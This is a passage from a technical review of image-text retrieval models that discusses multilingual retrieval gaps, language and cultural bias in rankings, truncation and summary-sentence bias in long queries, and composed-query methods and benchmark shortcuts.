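The result for the unrelated caption shows that the state's content has to match the image, and that resembling an English state is not enough. Random noise of the same magnitude did even worse, at 1.6% and 3.2%. Replacing a token in the middle of the sentence instead of the EOS raised MetaCLIP 2's average to only 49.6%. The source does not have to be English. A French state raised Swahili to 78.7%, and averaging the states from all six high-resource languages raised it to 88.0%.

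Those last two figures also show the limits of the experiment. The English and French captions in XM3600 are separate descriptions of the same picture rather than translations of the Swahili one, so the substitution adds new information as well as a better-formed state. The French captions retrieve better than the English ones on their own and also make better replacements. MetaCLIP 2's French score rises from 84.4% to 88.1% with an English state, although the English captions alone reach only 69.4%. The last blocks apparently combine information from both captions.

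The experiment shows that the last three blocks and the image encoder work well when they receive a good state, so most of the damage must occur earlier in the text encoder. It does not show that the meaning of the Swahili caption survives anywhere in the network. Han and colleagues do not report a test with a state taken from an English translation of the same Swahili caption. Such a state would add no new details, so its score would show how well retrieval could work from the user's own words. The substitution also can't serve as a repair, because it requires an English description of the image that the user is still looking for.

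The effect of the substitution depends on its depth. When Han and colleagues replaced the EOS state soon after the first few blocks, low-resource R@1 changed by only +1.4 points with MetaCLIP 2 and −0.1 with SigLIP 2, presumably because the later blocks overwrite the new state with information from the remaining Swahili tokens. A lasting fix at that depth would have to change how the encoder processes all the tokens.

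### Retraining the first text blocks

Han and colleagues tried such a repair by retraining the first four of MetaCLIP 2's 24 text blocks and the first three of SigLIP 2's 27. They kept the later blocks and the image encoder fixed, so an operator could use the retrained text encoder with an existing index.

The training data contained no images. They took a million English captions and used a language model, GLM-5.1, to translate them into the other ten languages. For each caption $g$ they computed a target $a_g$, the average of the original model's embeddings of that caption in all eleven languages, rescaled to length 1. The loss was

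$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(z,a)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{g,L}\left[1-z_g^L\cdot a_g\right]$$

where $z_g^L$ is the new embedding of caption $g$ in language $L$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The contrastive term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ has the form of CLIP's loss, with the targets in place of the images. The second term pulls each caption directly towards its target. Training took about five hours on one H100 graphics processor for each model.

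| R@1 on XM3600, finding captions | MetaCLIP 2 before | MetaCLIP 2 after | SigLIP 2 before | SigLIP 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.1% | 42.1% | 12.4% | 35.7% |
| Telugu | 44.3% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 31.9% |
| Low-resource average | 44.1% | 53.7% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
| High-resource average | 78.1% | 79.8% | 63.3% | 68.6% |

The low-resource averages rose by 9.6 and 17.1 points for finding captions, and by 9.7 and 21.2 points for finding images. On the full set of 3,600 images, the gains in finding captions were smaller, at 7.5 and 10.7 points. The same recipe also raised the low-resource averages of three other multilingual models by between 10 and 37 points.

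Retrieval may become slightly less accurate for English users. On Flickr30k-200, R@1 for finding images using English captions fell from 84.3% to 82.2% with MetaCLIP 2 and from 86.5% to 83.1% with SigLIP 2.

Retrieval is more likely to get worse in languages left out of the training. When Han and colleagues retrained SigLIP 2 on only the six high-resource languages, the low-resource average on a small validation set dropped from 38% to 16%. Training on all eleven languages raised it to 49%. The main results cover only low-resource languages that were part of the training, five in all, so they don't show the effect on Yoruba or Maori. Han and colleagues left Maori out because its machine translations were not good enough. An operator who serves other languages should include them in the training or check that retrieval in them has not become worse.

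The retraining shows that changes to the early blocks can recover part of the loss, and the substitution shows that the last few blocks can already handle a good state. Neither explains why the early blocks process Swahili badly. Truncation is an unlikely reason. SigLIP 2 splits the low-resource languages into 1.6 to 2.8 times as many tokens as English, but its 64-token limit cut off at most 0.3% of the captions in any language. Splitting words into many small pieces might still make them harder to learn. Han and colleagues leave this possibility open, along with differences in encoder type and the amount of training data.

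### The amount of training data

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of data directly by training SigLIP models on 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion different image-text pairs from the web. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so the smallest dataset was repeated about 100 times. The paper's detailed tables report error rates rather than recall. The figures below are converted to R@1 and are for finding captions on the full XM3600 with the largest model.

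| Different pairs in the training data | Bengali | German |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| 10 billion | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| 100 billion | 43.3% | 78.1% |

More varied data helped Bengali far more than German. Most of the gain came with the first tenfold increase, and Bengali was still 35 points behind German with 100 billion pairs.

The number of different captions in a language only partly explains its score. The largest dataset has about 113 million Bengali pairs (0.113% of the collection), and the model trained on it scored 43.3% in Bengali. The smallest has about 39 million German pairs (3.9%), and the model trained on it scored 70.8% in German. Bengali scored lower despite having almost three times as many different examples. But the German pairs were repeated, so the model still processed about 34 times as much German text as Bengali. German may also benefit from its similarity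 to English and from more specific captions in XM3600.

A language's share of the training examples may matter as well as its number of different captions. Wang and colleagues tested this by raising each of seven low-resource languages to 1% of the training examples, a 28-fold increase for Telugu, which starts at 0.036%. Retrieval improved considerably in low-resource languages and declined slightly in high-resource ones. They added no new captions to the collection, so repeating scarce ones more often can help.

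The other evidence is correlational. Han and colleagues measured how far each language's EOS state is from the English one after the early blocks, then compared that distance with the language's share of Wang and colleagues' collection. Rarer languages were further from English, with rank correlations of −0.88 for MetaCLIP 2 and −0.64 for SigLIP 2, but the comparison included only ten languages.

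Manea and colleagues compared strict accuracy on MultiInpaintCOCO with several properties of its 14 languages. Accuracy correlated most strongly with the amount of text in FineWeb2, a large web corpus, with a rank correlation of 0.56 averaged over twelve models. The correlation was 0.46 for similarity to English and 0.37 for the number of native speakers. With 14 languages, a single correlation has to reach about 0.54 to differ reliably from zero, so these results are weak evidence for ranking the predictors. The amount of web text is also only a proxy for the amount of image captions the models learned from.

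Individual languages show what the correlation misses:

| Strict accuracy | English | German | Slovak | Japanese | Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (SO400M) | 70.5% | 70.5% | 65.9% | 51.1% | 42.7% |
| MEXMA-SigLIP 2 | 67.8% | 68.7% | 67.1% | 64.2% | 65.7% |

SigLIP 2 does worst in Azerbaijani, which has the least web text of the 14 languages, at 29 gigabytes. But it also does much worse in Japanese than in German or Slovak, even though Japanese has about 1,650 gigabytes, as much as German and 18 times as much as Slovak. All four sizes of SigLIP 2 have this weakness in Japanese, which Manea and colleagues do not explain.

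MEXMA-SigLIP 2 combines a SigLIP image encoder with a different multilingual text encoder. The error margins of its scores overlap across all 14 languages. Image retrieval can therefore still work in a language with few web captions, and switching to a better text encoder is one of the main fixes to consider.

### Captions in common languages rank too high

Recall within one language doesn't measure how a system ranks texts in different languages against each other. This ranking matters when the system uses an image to search for text, or when it stores captions in many languages alongside the images. The problem doesn't arise when the system compares a text query only with image vectors.

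Manea and colleagues gave each model an image with a correct caption in one language and a wrong caption in another. If language played no role, models would make about as many errors whichever language had the correct caption. On average, models chose a wrong English caption over a correct Azerbaijani one more often than the reverse, by 24 errors per 100 test items. The difference was 15 for Slovak, 9 for German and 5 for Arabic and Hindi.

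CLIP-style models showed less of this bias than generative vision-language models, and their bias did not always favour English. The smaller NLLB-SigLIP model was biased against European languages, and the SigLIP 2 models against Hindi and Japanese. When the wrong caption described an unrelated picture, the models rarely made a mistake in any language. The bias matters mainly when two captions fit the image almost equally well, as they often do in a large collection.

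Here the language marker may do harm. If the two captions carry different markers $c_1$ and $c_2$, the difference in their scores becomes

$$(t_1-t_2)\cdot v+(c_1-c_2)\cdot v$$

and the second term no longer cancels. Erasing the marker might therefore make a mixed-language ranking fairer, even though it does nothing for recall within one language. Han and colleagues tested only one language at a time, so this remains to be tried.

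Saengsukhiran, Chomphooyod and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Perspectival Biases in Cross-Modal Retrieval*, measured the same kind of bias in longer rankings. They searched all the XM3600 captions, in 36 languages at once, with each image as the query. Since every language has correct captions, no language should dominate the results. Their measure first computes a weighted share for each language $l$ among the first $k$ results:

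$$Q_l=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w(i)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{result } i \text{ is in } l]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w(i)},\qquad w(i)=\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

If five English captions rank ahead of five Thai captions, a plain count gives each language 50%, but weighting by rank gives English 65%. The bias score is the divergence of the weighted shares from an equal split.

Every model that Saengsukhiran and colleagues tested favoured common languages to some degree. The original CLIP had a bias score of 15.4, and the better of two models trained to align many languages with CLIP's image vectors had 12.7. They describe the latter model's bias as near zero, which a score of 12.7 does not support. Ten results cannot represent 36 languages equally, so even the fairest possible ranking would score above zero. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models but do not show how far any model is from fair. They did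 not test MetaCLIP 2 or SigLIP 2.

### Results drawn towards the culture of the query's language

A text query can also retrieve images associated with its language instead of its meaning. To measure this, Saengsukhiran and colleagues built 3XCM, a set of 11,724 images of 138 everyday concepts, such as trains and food, from 16 countries. In one test, the query is the Thai word for "train", and the model must choose among a train from another country, a Thai dance and the Eiffel Tower.

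| Model | Right object | Culture of the query's language | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (L/14) | 51.2% | 40.8% | 8.0% |
| GME-Qwen2-7B | 84.6% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| XLM-R-B/16plus | 87.5% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

CLIP often recognises little more than a query's script, and its errors favour the culture of the query's language by five to one. GME-Qwen2-7B, a generalist embedding model, makes far fewer errors, but they still favour that culture by almost three to one. The errors of XLM-R-B/16plus, the multilingual model with the lowest bias score in the caption test, show no overall cultural bias. This bias was generally stronger in languages whose embeddings formed a separate cluster (correlation 0.68), which suggests that it is largely a by-product of poor understanding of the language.

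The test overstates how common the problem would be in practice because it includes no images of Thai trains. Someone who searches for "wedding" in Thai may well want a Thai wedding, in which case the association between the language and the country helps.

Favouring images from the query language's own culture is clearly an error when the user names another country. A second test used queries such as "train of Japan" in Thai, with six images to choose from. GME-Qwen2-7B chose the Japanese train in 59.8% of cases, a train from the query language's own culture in 20.8%, and one from a third country in 10.8%. XLM-R-L/14, another of the aligned multilingual models, was right in 77.8% of cases and chose the other two kinds of train about equally often (7.2% and 6.9%). Translating the query into English would remove the Thai cue, but it might bias the results towards images from English-speaking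 countries.

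## Queries longer than the captions used in training

Queries in plain English can also fail when they run to several sentences. Sometimes the text runs past the model's token limit and the end never reaches the encoder. Sometimes the text fits, but its later part has little influence on the embedding. And some models depend on an opening sentence that sums up the picture (a summary sentence), so they lose accuracy when a query has none. An operator can tell these failures apart by editing a few queries and searching again:

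| Failure | Edit to the query | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text past the token limit | Replace everything after the limit with unrelated words | The embedding stays exactly the same |
| Weak influence within the limit | Put a distinguishing detail near the end, then at the start | The correct image ranks much higher when the detail comes first |
| Dependence on a summary sentence | Add an opening sentence that only sums up the rest | The correct image moves up, although the query contains no new facts |

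### Text past the token limit

CLIP's 77-token limit includes one start marker and one end marker, which leaves 75 tokens for the text. SigLIP 2's limit is 64 tokens. The paragraph below uses common words, so each word or punctuation mark counts as about one token.

> A small kitchen with a wooden table near a window. On the table there is a blue bowl full of green apples, and next to it a white cup with no handle. The wall behind the table is yellow, and a round clock sits above the door. Two chairs stand by the table, and one of them has **(SigLIP 2 stops here, at 64 tokens)** a red coat over its back. On the floor there **(CLIP stops here, at 77 tokens)** is a black cat asleep in a basket.

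The exact cutoff can shift by a word or two, depending on the tokenizer. Truncation removes the cat from the query for both models, and also removes the coat for SigLIP 2. If the gallery contains two photographs of this kitchen that differ only in the cat, neither model can use the query to choose between them.

*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports how often captions exceed these limits. The captions were written by vision-language models for existing image collections, mostly from the web, to train image generators. Each row covers a sample of 100,000 captions, except the last, which covers 4,494. The last column is for Long-CLIP, which has a longer limit.

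| Caption set | Average length in CLIP tokens | Over 64 (SigLIP 2) | Over 77 (CLIP) | Over 248 (Long-CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC12M, short tags | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PD12M | 47 | 12.8% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Recap-DataComp | 62 | 41.7% | 25.2% | 0.01% |
| CC12M, LLaVA-NeXT | 88 | 64.1% | 57.6% | 0.5% |
| CC12M, the audit's own captions | 231 | 99.98% | 99.97% | 31.2% |
| CC12M, "as descriptive as possible" | 425 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |

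These are captions rather than user queries, but a pasted description of the same length would be subject to the same limit. The rates include every caption that loses any text. In CLIP, an 88-token caption loses only its last few words, while a 425-token caption loses more than four-fifths of its text.

How much truncation hurts retrieval depends on what the removed text contained. Oh and colleagues used Long-CLIP to search 4,494 images, first with full captions and then with only the first 64 words of each. R@1 fell from 90.2% to 85.0% for their own captions and from 88.2% to 78.9% for the longest set, which is lower than the 84.2% for the short 15-token tags. Captions in the longest set often open with phrases such as "This is a richly detailed", which fit almost any picture and use up part of the 64-word limit. Someone who has to shorten a long query should therefore remove such phrases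 first.

### The effective length of about 20 tokens

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-CLIP*, measured how much of the text within its input limit CLIP uses. They collected Urban-200, a set of 200 similar photographs of busy city scenes with captions averaging about 101 words, and searched with increasingly long portions of each caption. CLIP's R@1 rose quickly up to about 20 tokens and only slowly after that, so they put its effective length (the point beyond which more text hardly improves retrieval) at no more than 20 tokens. The retrained model, Long-CLIP, kept improving as more of each caption was included, so the later text did contain useful details.

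The figure of 20 is rough, because with 200 queries and a recall of 46%, the standard error is 3.5 points, which makes a gradual rise hard to distinguish from a plateau. Later results also show that CLIP can use text beyond the first 20 tokens. Lavoie and colleagues compared searches using the first two sentences of each caption with searches using only the first. In DOCCI, the first sentence takes up about 25 tokens, yet leaving out the second lowered CLIP's R@1 for finding captions by 9.5 points. On Urban1k, a larger version of Urban-200, the loss was 21.5 points, so effective length depends on the gallery as well as the model. Lavoie and colleagues suggest that many Urban1k captions open with similar sentences, so CLIP needs the second one to tell the images apart.

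CLIP adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each token to mark its place in the text. Most training captions were short, so the vectors for later positions are poorly trained. This probably explains why text late in a long query has so little influence.

Long-CLIP keeps the first 20 position embeddings as they are and stretches the other 57 to cover four times as many positions, which gives 20 + 4 × 57 = 248. A new position $p$ above 20 corresponds to the old position

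$$20+\frac{p-20}{4}$$

and takes a weighted average of the two nearest old vectors. Position 30, for example, falls at 22.5, halfway between the old positions 22 and 23.

The model then trained on about a million images from ShareGPT4V, which have long machine-written captions. One loss matched each image with its full caption, and a second matched a version of the image embedding, reduced to its main components, with a short summary. On Urban-200, R@1 for retrieving images rose from 46.0% to 79.0%.

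A simpler method that stretched all the positions equally and trained only on long captions did almost as well on Urban-200, at 78.0%. But on COCO's short captions, it lowered R@1 for finding images from 32.7% to 21.8%, while Long-CLIP raised it to 40.4%. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the first 20 positions unchanged prevented most of this drop. Later models have overtaken Long-CLIP's 2024 results on long queries, and its training left one weakness in place.

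### Moving and removing the summary sentence

Lavoie and colleagues found this weakness by editing captions in three ways.

The first test placed one to five copies of "This is a photo." before the first two sentences of each DOCCI caption. The copies add almost no information but push the useful words to later positions. Retrieval got worse for CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and much worse for the two SigLIP models after only one or two copies. Results with five copies are harder to interpret because the original text averages 40.4 tokens in SigLIP 2's tokenizer and the copies add about 25 more, so many captions would exceed the 64-token limit. With one or two copies, most captions should still fit, so truncation cannot explain most of the loss.

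The second test only swapped the first two sentences. All four models got worse at finding the DOCCI caption for an image, and SigLIP 2 dropped the most, by 8.5 points. For both SigLIP models, the two swapped sentences worked no better than the first sentence alone. The original CLIP was less sensitive to the order. Its R@1 for finding images on Urban1k changed by only +0.1 points, though its recall there was low to begin with.

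The third test used full DOCCI captions with Long-CLIP, which has room for most of them. Exchanging the first and fourth sentences lowered R@1 for finding images by 9.7 points. Removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1 points. (Mila's *Why Vision-Language Models Are Shortsighted*, a summary from the research institute where most of the team works, describes the exchange as one between the first and second sentences, but the 9.7 points are for the first and fourth.)

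The loss of 9.7 points is the clearer evidence of bias, because the query still contains the same sentences. Some of that loss may come from broken references, as when a sentence about "the other chair" now comes before any mention of a chair. Removing the summary also removes information, so even an unbiased model would lose some accuracy. A preference for early positions cannot explain the 17.1-point loss, because removing the summary moves every remaining sentence closer to the start. That loss must come from the missing information, dependence on a summary, or both.

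Two changes to the text encoder did not fix the problem. TULIP, a 2025 model, represents the distances between tokens instead of their absolute positions. Its larger version still lost 7.3 points when the summary was moved and 16.1 when it was missing. Lavoie and colleagues also retrained Long-CLIP to average the outputs of all its tokens instead of using only the last one. The retrained model lost 11.0 points when the summary was moved, compared with 10.4 for the usual design. These results suggest that the training captions are the main cause.

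### Why training on long captions leaves the shortcut in place

The long captions used for training average 169 tokens, but they also open with a summary, for example that three giraffes stand in a zoo enclosure. The summary alone is often enough to identify the right image in a batch, so the contrastive loss does little to train the model to use the rest of the caption.

The size of the training signal shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns to the right image for a caption, and $s$ the similarity between the two. The derivative of that caption's loss is

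$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s}=-\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

If the summary alone raises $p$ to 0.99, the training signal is only one-fiftieth as strong as at $p = 0.5$. Details in later sentences could still improve the embedding, but learning them would barely reduce the loss.

Long-CLIP's second loss makes this worse because it uses only the summary sentence as the short caption. After training, the average similarity between a DOCCI image and its caption was 0.320 for the summary alone and 0.308 for the full text. This suggests that the model fits images to summaries more closely than to full descriptions, although a query's similarity to the right image does not determine that image's rank.

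### How DeBias-CLIP changes the training captions

Lavoie and colleagues therefore changed the text used for training and left the architecture of Long-CLIP as it was. Their model, DeBias-CLIP, still trains on each full caption, but it builds the short caption differently:

1. Remove the opening summary sentence.
2. Choose a random number of the remaining sentences and join them in random order.
3. Place a random number of blank padding tokens in front, so that the text begins at a later position.
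4. Compute one contrastive loss for this short caption and one for the full caption, and add them with a fixed weight for each.

For the kitchen paragraph, a short caption might start at position 90 and contain the sentence about the chairs followed by the one about the bowl. The model now has to match the image using details alone, wherever they appear.

The table gives R@1 for finding images with the B/16 size of CLIP.

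| Model | Urban1k | DCI | DOCCI | COCO (short captions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 32.7% |
| Long-CLIP | 79.5% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 40.4% |
| DeBias-CLIP | 93.0% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 43.0% |

Part of DeBias-CLIP's lead over Long-CLIP comes from training for three passes through the data instead of one. With three passes, Long-CLIP reached 82.7% on Urban1k and 75.2% on DOCCI, so the new captions account for the remaining lead of about 10 points on Urban1k and 5 on DOCCI. Nearly all of this improvement came from removing the summary. Sampling and padding together mainly helped with short queries, adding about a point on COCO and Flickr30k.

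The edited captions show how much of the bias remains. These results are for retrieving DOCCI images with the larger L/14 model size. SmartCLIP, another long-caption model, trains on captions cut off after a random number of sentences, so the opening summary is always included.

| Model | R@1 with the full caption | Change when the first and fourth sentences swap | Change when the first sentence is missing |
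|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | 78.6% | −8.7 | −18.3 |
| SmartCLIP | 82.5% | −6.9 | −15.9 |
| TULIP | 79.1% | −7.3 | −16.1 |
| DeBias-CLIP | 85.6% | −2.0 | −12.1 |

Removing the first sentence of the training captions also helps SmartCLIP. When Lavoie and colleagues retrained its B/16 version this way, R@1 rose from 87.4% to 92.5% on Urban1k and from 78.0% to 81.8% on DOCCI, and barely changed on COCO.

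The recipe is less effective at removing the bias from SigLIP 2. After the same training, moving the summary still lowered a SigLIP 2 model's DOCCI score by 6.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the CLIP version of similar size. The SigLIP 2 model scored lower than the CLIP version on Urban1k (87.2% against 93.0%) but higher on DOCCI (83.0% against 80.0%) and much higher on COCO (51.9% against 43.0%). If most queries are short, SigLIP 2 may still be the better starting point.

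Long-CLIP and DeBias-CLIP change the image encoder along with the text encoder, so an operator has to re-embed the gallery to use either as tested. Zhang and colleagues report that Long-CLIP's text encoder can replace CLIP's in an image generator without more training. This suggests its embeddings stay fairly close to CLIP's, but it does not show how well retrieval would work if the new text encoder were used with an index built by CLIP's original image encoder.

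### Urban1k, DCI and DOCCI

| Benchmark | Images | Average tokens | Source of the captions | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban1k | 1,000 | 131 | GPT-4V, a vision-language model | Summary, then details of a city scene |
| DCI | 7,800 | 174 | People | Separate short caption, then a summary and details |
| DOCCI | 5,000 | 142 | People | Summary, then details |

Images in the Urban1k benchmark resemble one another, so a model needs the details to tell them apart. DOCCI has more varied images, so a summary is enough to identify more of them. DCI's original annotations run to about 1,000 words per image, according to *β-CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), but the usual retrieval test uses much shorter texts.

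DCI queries also contain two summaries, because testers place the separate short caption in front of a long caption that already opens with one. The short caption may add a few facts, but much of it probably repeats the long one. A variant called Long-DCI omits the short caption, and text-to-image R@1 is then about 10 points lower for CLIP, Long-CLIP and DeBias-CLIP. Results are therefore hard to compare across papers that report "DCI" without saying which version they used.

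Scores also depend on whether a model was trained on captions from the same source. Truong, Ta Quang and Le (2025), in *MulCLIP*, trained one copy of their model on DOCCI and another on DCI. At the B/16 size, the copy trained on DOCCI found the right DOCCI image for 82.2% of captions, and the copy trained on DCI did so for 73.8%. If an operator's queries do not resemble DOCCI captions, accuracy will probably be closer to 73.8%, or lower.

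All three benchmarks use captions that a person or model wrote while looking at the image. The caption starts with the whole scene, then adds details, and nearly every sentence describes something visible. Some real queries have this form, such as a product description or a machine-written caption pasted into the search box, but a passage cut from a document usually does not. A passage from the history of a town might begin "By then the council had refused the plan twice", mention the bridge in the photograph only in its third sentence, and end with the cost of repairs. It does not summarize the image, and most of its words match nothing in the picture.

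Lavoie and colleagues make the same criticism and call for benchmarks that match images to pages from textbooks and reports. Until such benchmarks are common, the result with the first sentence removed is more relevant to document search. Even that result is probably too optimistic, because the remaining sentences still describe the image. The Wikipedia passages in GRAPE's tests are closer to the queries used in document search.

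### Effects on short queries and classification

Most systems receive both short and long queries, so a model that improves only on paragraph-length queries may be a poor replacement. Three later training methods show how large the side effects can be.

MulCLIP, from December 2025, stretches the position embeddings in the same way as Long-CLIP and matches text to images at three levels. It compares the whole image with the full caption and with the caption's opening sentence, individual words with small patches of the image, and each sentence with the patches that fit it best. Like Long-CLIP, it uses the opening sentence as a separate short caption, a practice that DeBias-CLIP abandoned. MulCLIP was trained on only 9,647 images from DOCCI and reached 77.3% on Urban1k. GOAL, an earlier method trained on the same data, reached 73.2% and relies on a separate tool to divide images into regions.

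β-CLIP, also from December 2025, splits captions into sentences and phrases and matches each to the relevant parts of the image during training. Searches use ordinary stored embeddings. Zohra and colleagues trained it once with a loss like CLIP's and once with a loss like SigLIP's, which judges each pair separately. With the first loss, R@1 for finding COCO captions fell from 52.5% to 46.0%. With the second it rose to 54.0%, and the model also did better on Urban1k (91.8% against 89.0% for finding images). The decline on short text is therefore not an unavoidable cost of training on long captions.

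*ERCLIP* (Le, Tran and colleagues, October 2026) is meant for teams with little data. It trains for one pass over 20,000 images on a single graphics processor. For its first loss, it splits each long caption into sentences, encodes them separately and averages the results, so no part of the caption is cut off. A second loss matches the image with a short COCO caption, and a third penalises the model for moving its image and short-caption embeddings away from those of the original CLIP. During a search, ERCLIP works exactly like CLIP, so it still ignores everything in a query after the first 77 tokens.

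The table compares the methods at the B/16 size. The middle columns give R@1 for finding images, and β-CLIP's row is for the second loss. The CLIP baseline varies by about a point between papers.

| Model | Long captions in training | Urban1k | COCO | Change in ImageNet classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 53.4% | 32.7% | – |
| Long-CLIP | About 1 million | 79.5% | 40.4% | −1.6 points |
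| β-CLIP | About 1.2 million | 91.8% | 39.8% | – |
| MulCLIP | 9,647 | 77.3% | 37.7% | −9.8 points (ImageNet-v2) |
| ERCLIP | 20,000 | 75.7% | 44.5% | −4.3 points |

ERCLIP's result on Urban1k shows that truncation explains only part of CLIP's failure there. ERCLIP receives no more of the query than CLIP does and cuts off over 40% of an average caption, yet its R@1 rose by 22 points, which is 86% of Long-CLIP's improvement. Most of the improvement must come from better use of the first 77 tokens or from better image embeddings. The long training captions may not account for all of it, because ERCLIP also trained on short COCO captions. Le and colleagues did not train a version on the COCO captions alone, so the contribution of each is unknown. Training on COCO captions also gives ERCLIP an advantage on the COCO test, which uses captions in the same style.

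All the models in the table find COCO images better than the original CLIP, so full-sentence queries should not suffer. The classification results are less favorable. In these tests the model matches an image to a class name in a short phrase such as "a photo of a goldfinch", which is close to a search for one or two words. MulCLIP also lost 7 points on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 everyday classes, and its larger version lost 12.7 points on ImageNet-v2. ERCLIP's penalty for moving away from CLIP recovered between 30% and 42% of the loss on ImageNet. An operator whose users mostly type single keywords should test those queries separately before switching to any of these models.

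An operator who wants to keep the existing index has fewer options. One is to rewrite the query to make it shorter. Another could be to encode each sentence separately with the original CLIP and average the vectors, as ERCLIP does in training. The kitchen query's vector would then represent the cat again, but it would also give the yellow wall as much weight as the opening summary. Le and colleagues leave sentence-by-sentence search to future work.

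## Queries that combine an image with text

The original CLIP has no encoder for a composed query, such as a photograph of a blue car with the words "but red". Its text encoder never receives the photograph, so it cannot connect "red" with the car. The words also describe how one image differs from another, whereas a caption describes the content of a single image.

An operator can encode the image and text separately and combine the embeddings, which leaves the index unchanged. Generalist embedding models encode both together, but they need their own index.

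### Adding the image and text vectors

The simplest method adds the two vectors. If $v$ is the embedding of the photograph, $t$ the embedding of the text and $x$ a stored image vector, then

$$(v+t)\cdot x = v\cdot x + t\cdot x$$

Adding the query's image and text vectors is the same as adding their similarity scores with each candidate image. A candidate can therefore rank first by matching one part of the query very well, even if it does not match the other at all.

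This example uses invented vectors with three coordinates. The first measures resemblance to the model of car in the photograph, and the second measures colour, with red positive and blue negative. The third represents the modality gap, so it is zero for images and large for text. The photograph of the blue car is at (0.8, −0.6, 0) and the text "but red" is at (0, 0.4, 0.92).

| Image in the gallery | Stored vector | Similarity to the photograph | Similarity to "but red" | Sum |
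|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same car in blue | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.00 | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| Same car in red | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Red fire engine | (0, 1, 0) | −0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The blue car ranks first, although the user asked for a red one. The photograph dominates because its similarities range from −0.60 to 1.00, while those of the text range from −0.24 to 0.40. Doubling the weight of the text puts the red car first, with a score of 0.76 against 0.52 for the blue one. At six times the weight, the fire engine ranks first. Any weight between 1.5 and 5.5 works here, but the right range varies by query and an operator does not know it in advance.

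Multiplying the two scores works better in this example. The red car gets 0.07 and the other two images get −0.24, because a product is high only when both scores are. (Two negative scores would also give a positive product, so a real system has to shift the scores above zero first.)

In *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval*, Psomas, Retsinas and colleagues (2025) compared these methods using a large CLIP model on i-CIR, their benchmark in which each search is for one particular object. The scores are mean average precision.

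| Method | Score on i-CIR |
|---|---|
| Text only | 3.0% |
| Image only | 3.0% |
| Sum of the scores | 8.2% |
| Product of the scores | 17.5% |
| Product after centring | 28.3% |
| BASIC without query expansion | 34.4% |
| BASIC, the full method | 31.6% |

Centring subtracts the average image vector from every image vector and the average text vector from every text vector. It matters partly because adding a constant to every score can change how images rank when the photograph and text similarities are multiplied, but not when they are added. Suppose similarities to the photograph range from 0.6 to 0.8 and similarities to the text from 0.1 to 0.3. The highest photograph similarity is then only a third higher than the lowest, while the highest text similarity is three times the lowest, so the text dominates the product.

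BASIC also places the text in caption-like phrases, averages their embeddings, and removes directions associated with style and setting from the image comparison. The full method adds query expansion, which mixes the photograph's vector with those of the most similar gallery images. Query expansion helps on some other benchmarks but lowers the score on i-CIR. All these steps can run on the query side in about 70 milliseconds, with an existing index of CLIP vectors. The best trained method in the comparison, CoVR-2, scored 28.5%, no better than a centred product. However, Psomas and colleagues designed both i-CIR and BASIC. They also warn that multiplication may do worse than the text alone when one part of the query carries most of the information, as is the case for many queries in the older benchmarks.

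### CIRR, FashionIQ, LaSCo and CIRCO

| Benchmark | Images | Example text | Queries | Gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRR | Everyday scenes | "Show three bottles of soft drink" | 4,170 | 21,552 |
| FashionIQ | Clothing | "Is shiny and silver with shorter sleeves" | 6,003 | 18,853 |
| LaSCo | COCO photographs | "The boats are not docked" | 30,031 | 40,083 |
| CIRCO | COCO photographs | "has a dog of a different breed and shows a jolly roger" | 220 | 123,403 |

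The counts come from the audit by Attimonelli and colleagues, who used CIRCO's validation set because its test answers are not public. The FashionIQ gallery was probably larger than stated, because the correct image in one of their examples is ranked 72,901st. CIRCO is the only one of the four datasets that accepts more than one correct image per query.

According to Psomas and colleagues, the makers of CIRR, FashionIQ and CIRCO started with automatically selected pairs of similar images, then added text describing the difference. If the two images have little in common, the easiest way to describe the difference is to describe the target image. For example, "Show three bottles of soft drink" is an ordinary text query, and the reference image adds little to it.

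### An audit of unimodal shortcuts

A unimodal shortcut is a way to find the target of a composed query from its text alone or its image alone. In May 2026, Attimonelli and colleagues measured how often the four benchmarks allow one. They ran eleven generalist embedding models, including the commercial Gemini Embedding 2 and Voyage MM-3.5, on every query under three conditions:

1. The model receives the reference image and the text.
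2. The model receives the text with a plain black image in place of the reference.
3. The model receives the reference image without the text.

They then took the best rank that any model achieved from one input. With $r_p^{\text{txt}}(i)$ as the rank of the correct image for query $i$ when model $p$ has only the text, the best text-only rank is

$$r_*^{\text{txt}}(i)=\min_p r_p^{\text{txt}}(i)$$

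and the best image-only rank has the same form. A query counts as a shortcut if either rank is 10 or better. If neither is, but at least one model finds the target in its first ten results using both inputs, the query requires composition. If no model finds it in any condition, the query is unresolved.

| Share of queries | CIRR | FashionIQ | LaSCo | CIRCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut, total** | **83.6%** | **32.2%** | **38.7%** | **74.5%** |
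| Text alone is enough | 53.8% | 25.9% | 21.2% | 24.5% |
| Image alone is enough | 8.9% | 4.9% | 10.5% | 28.6% |
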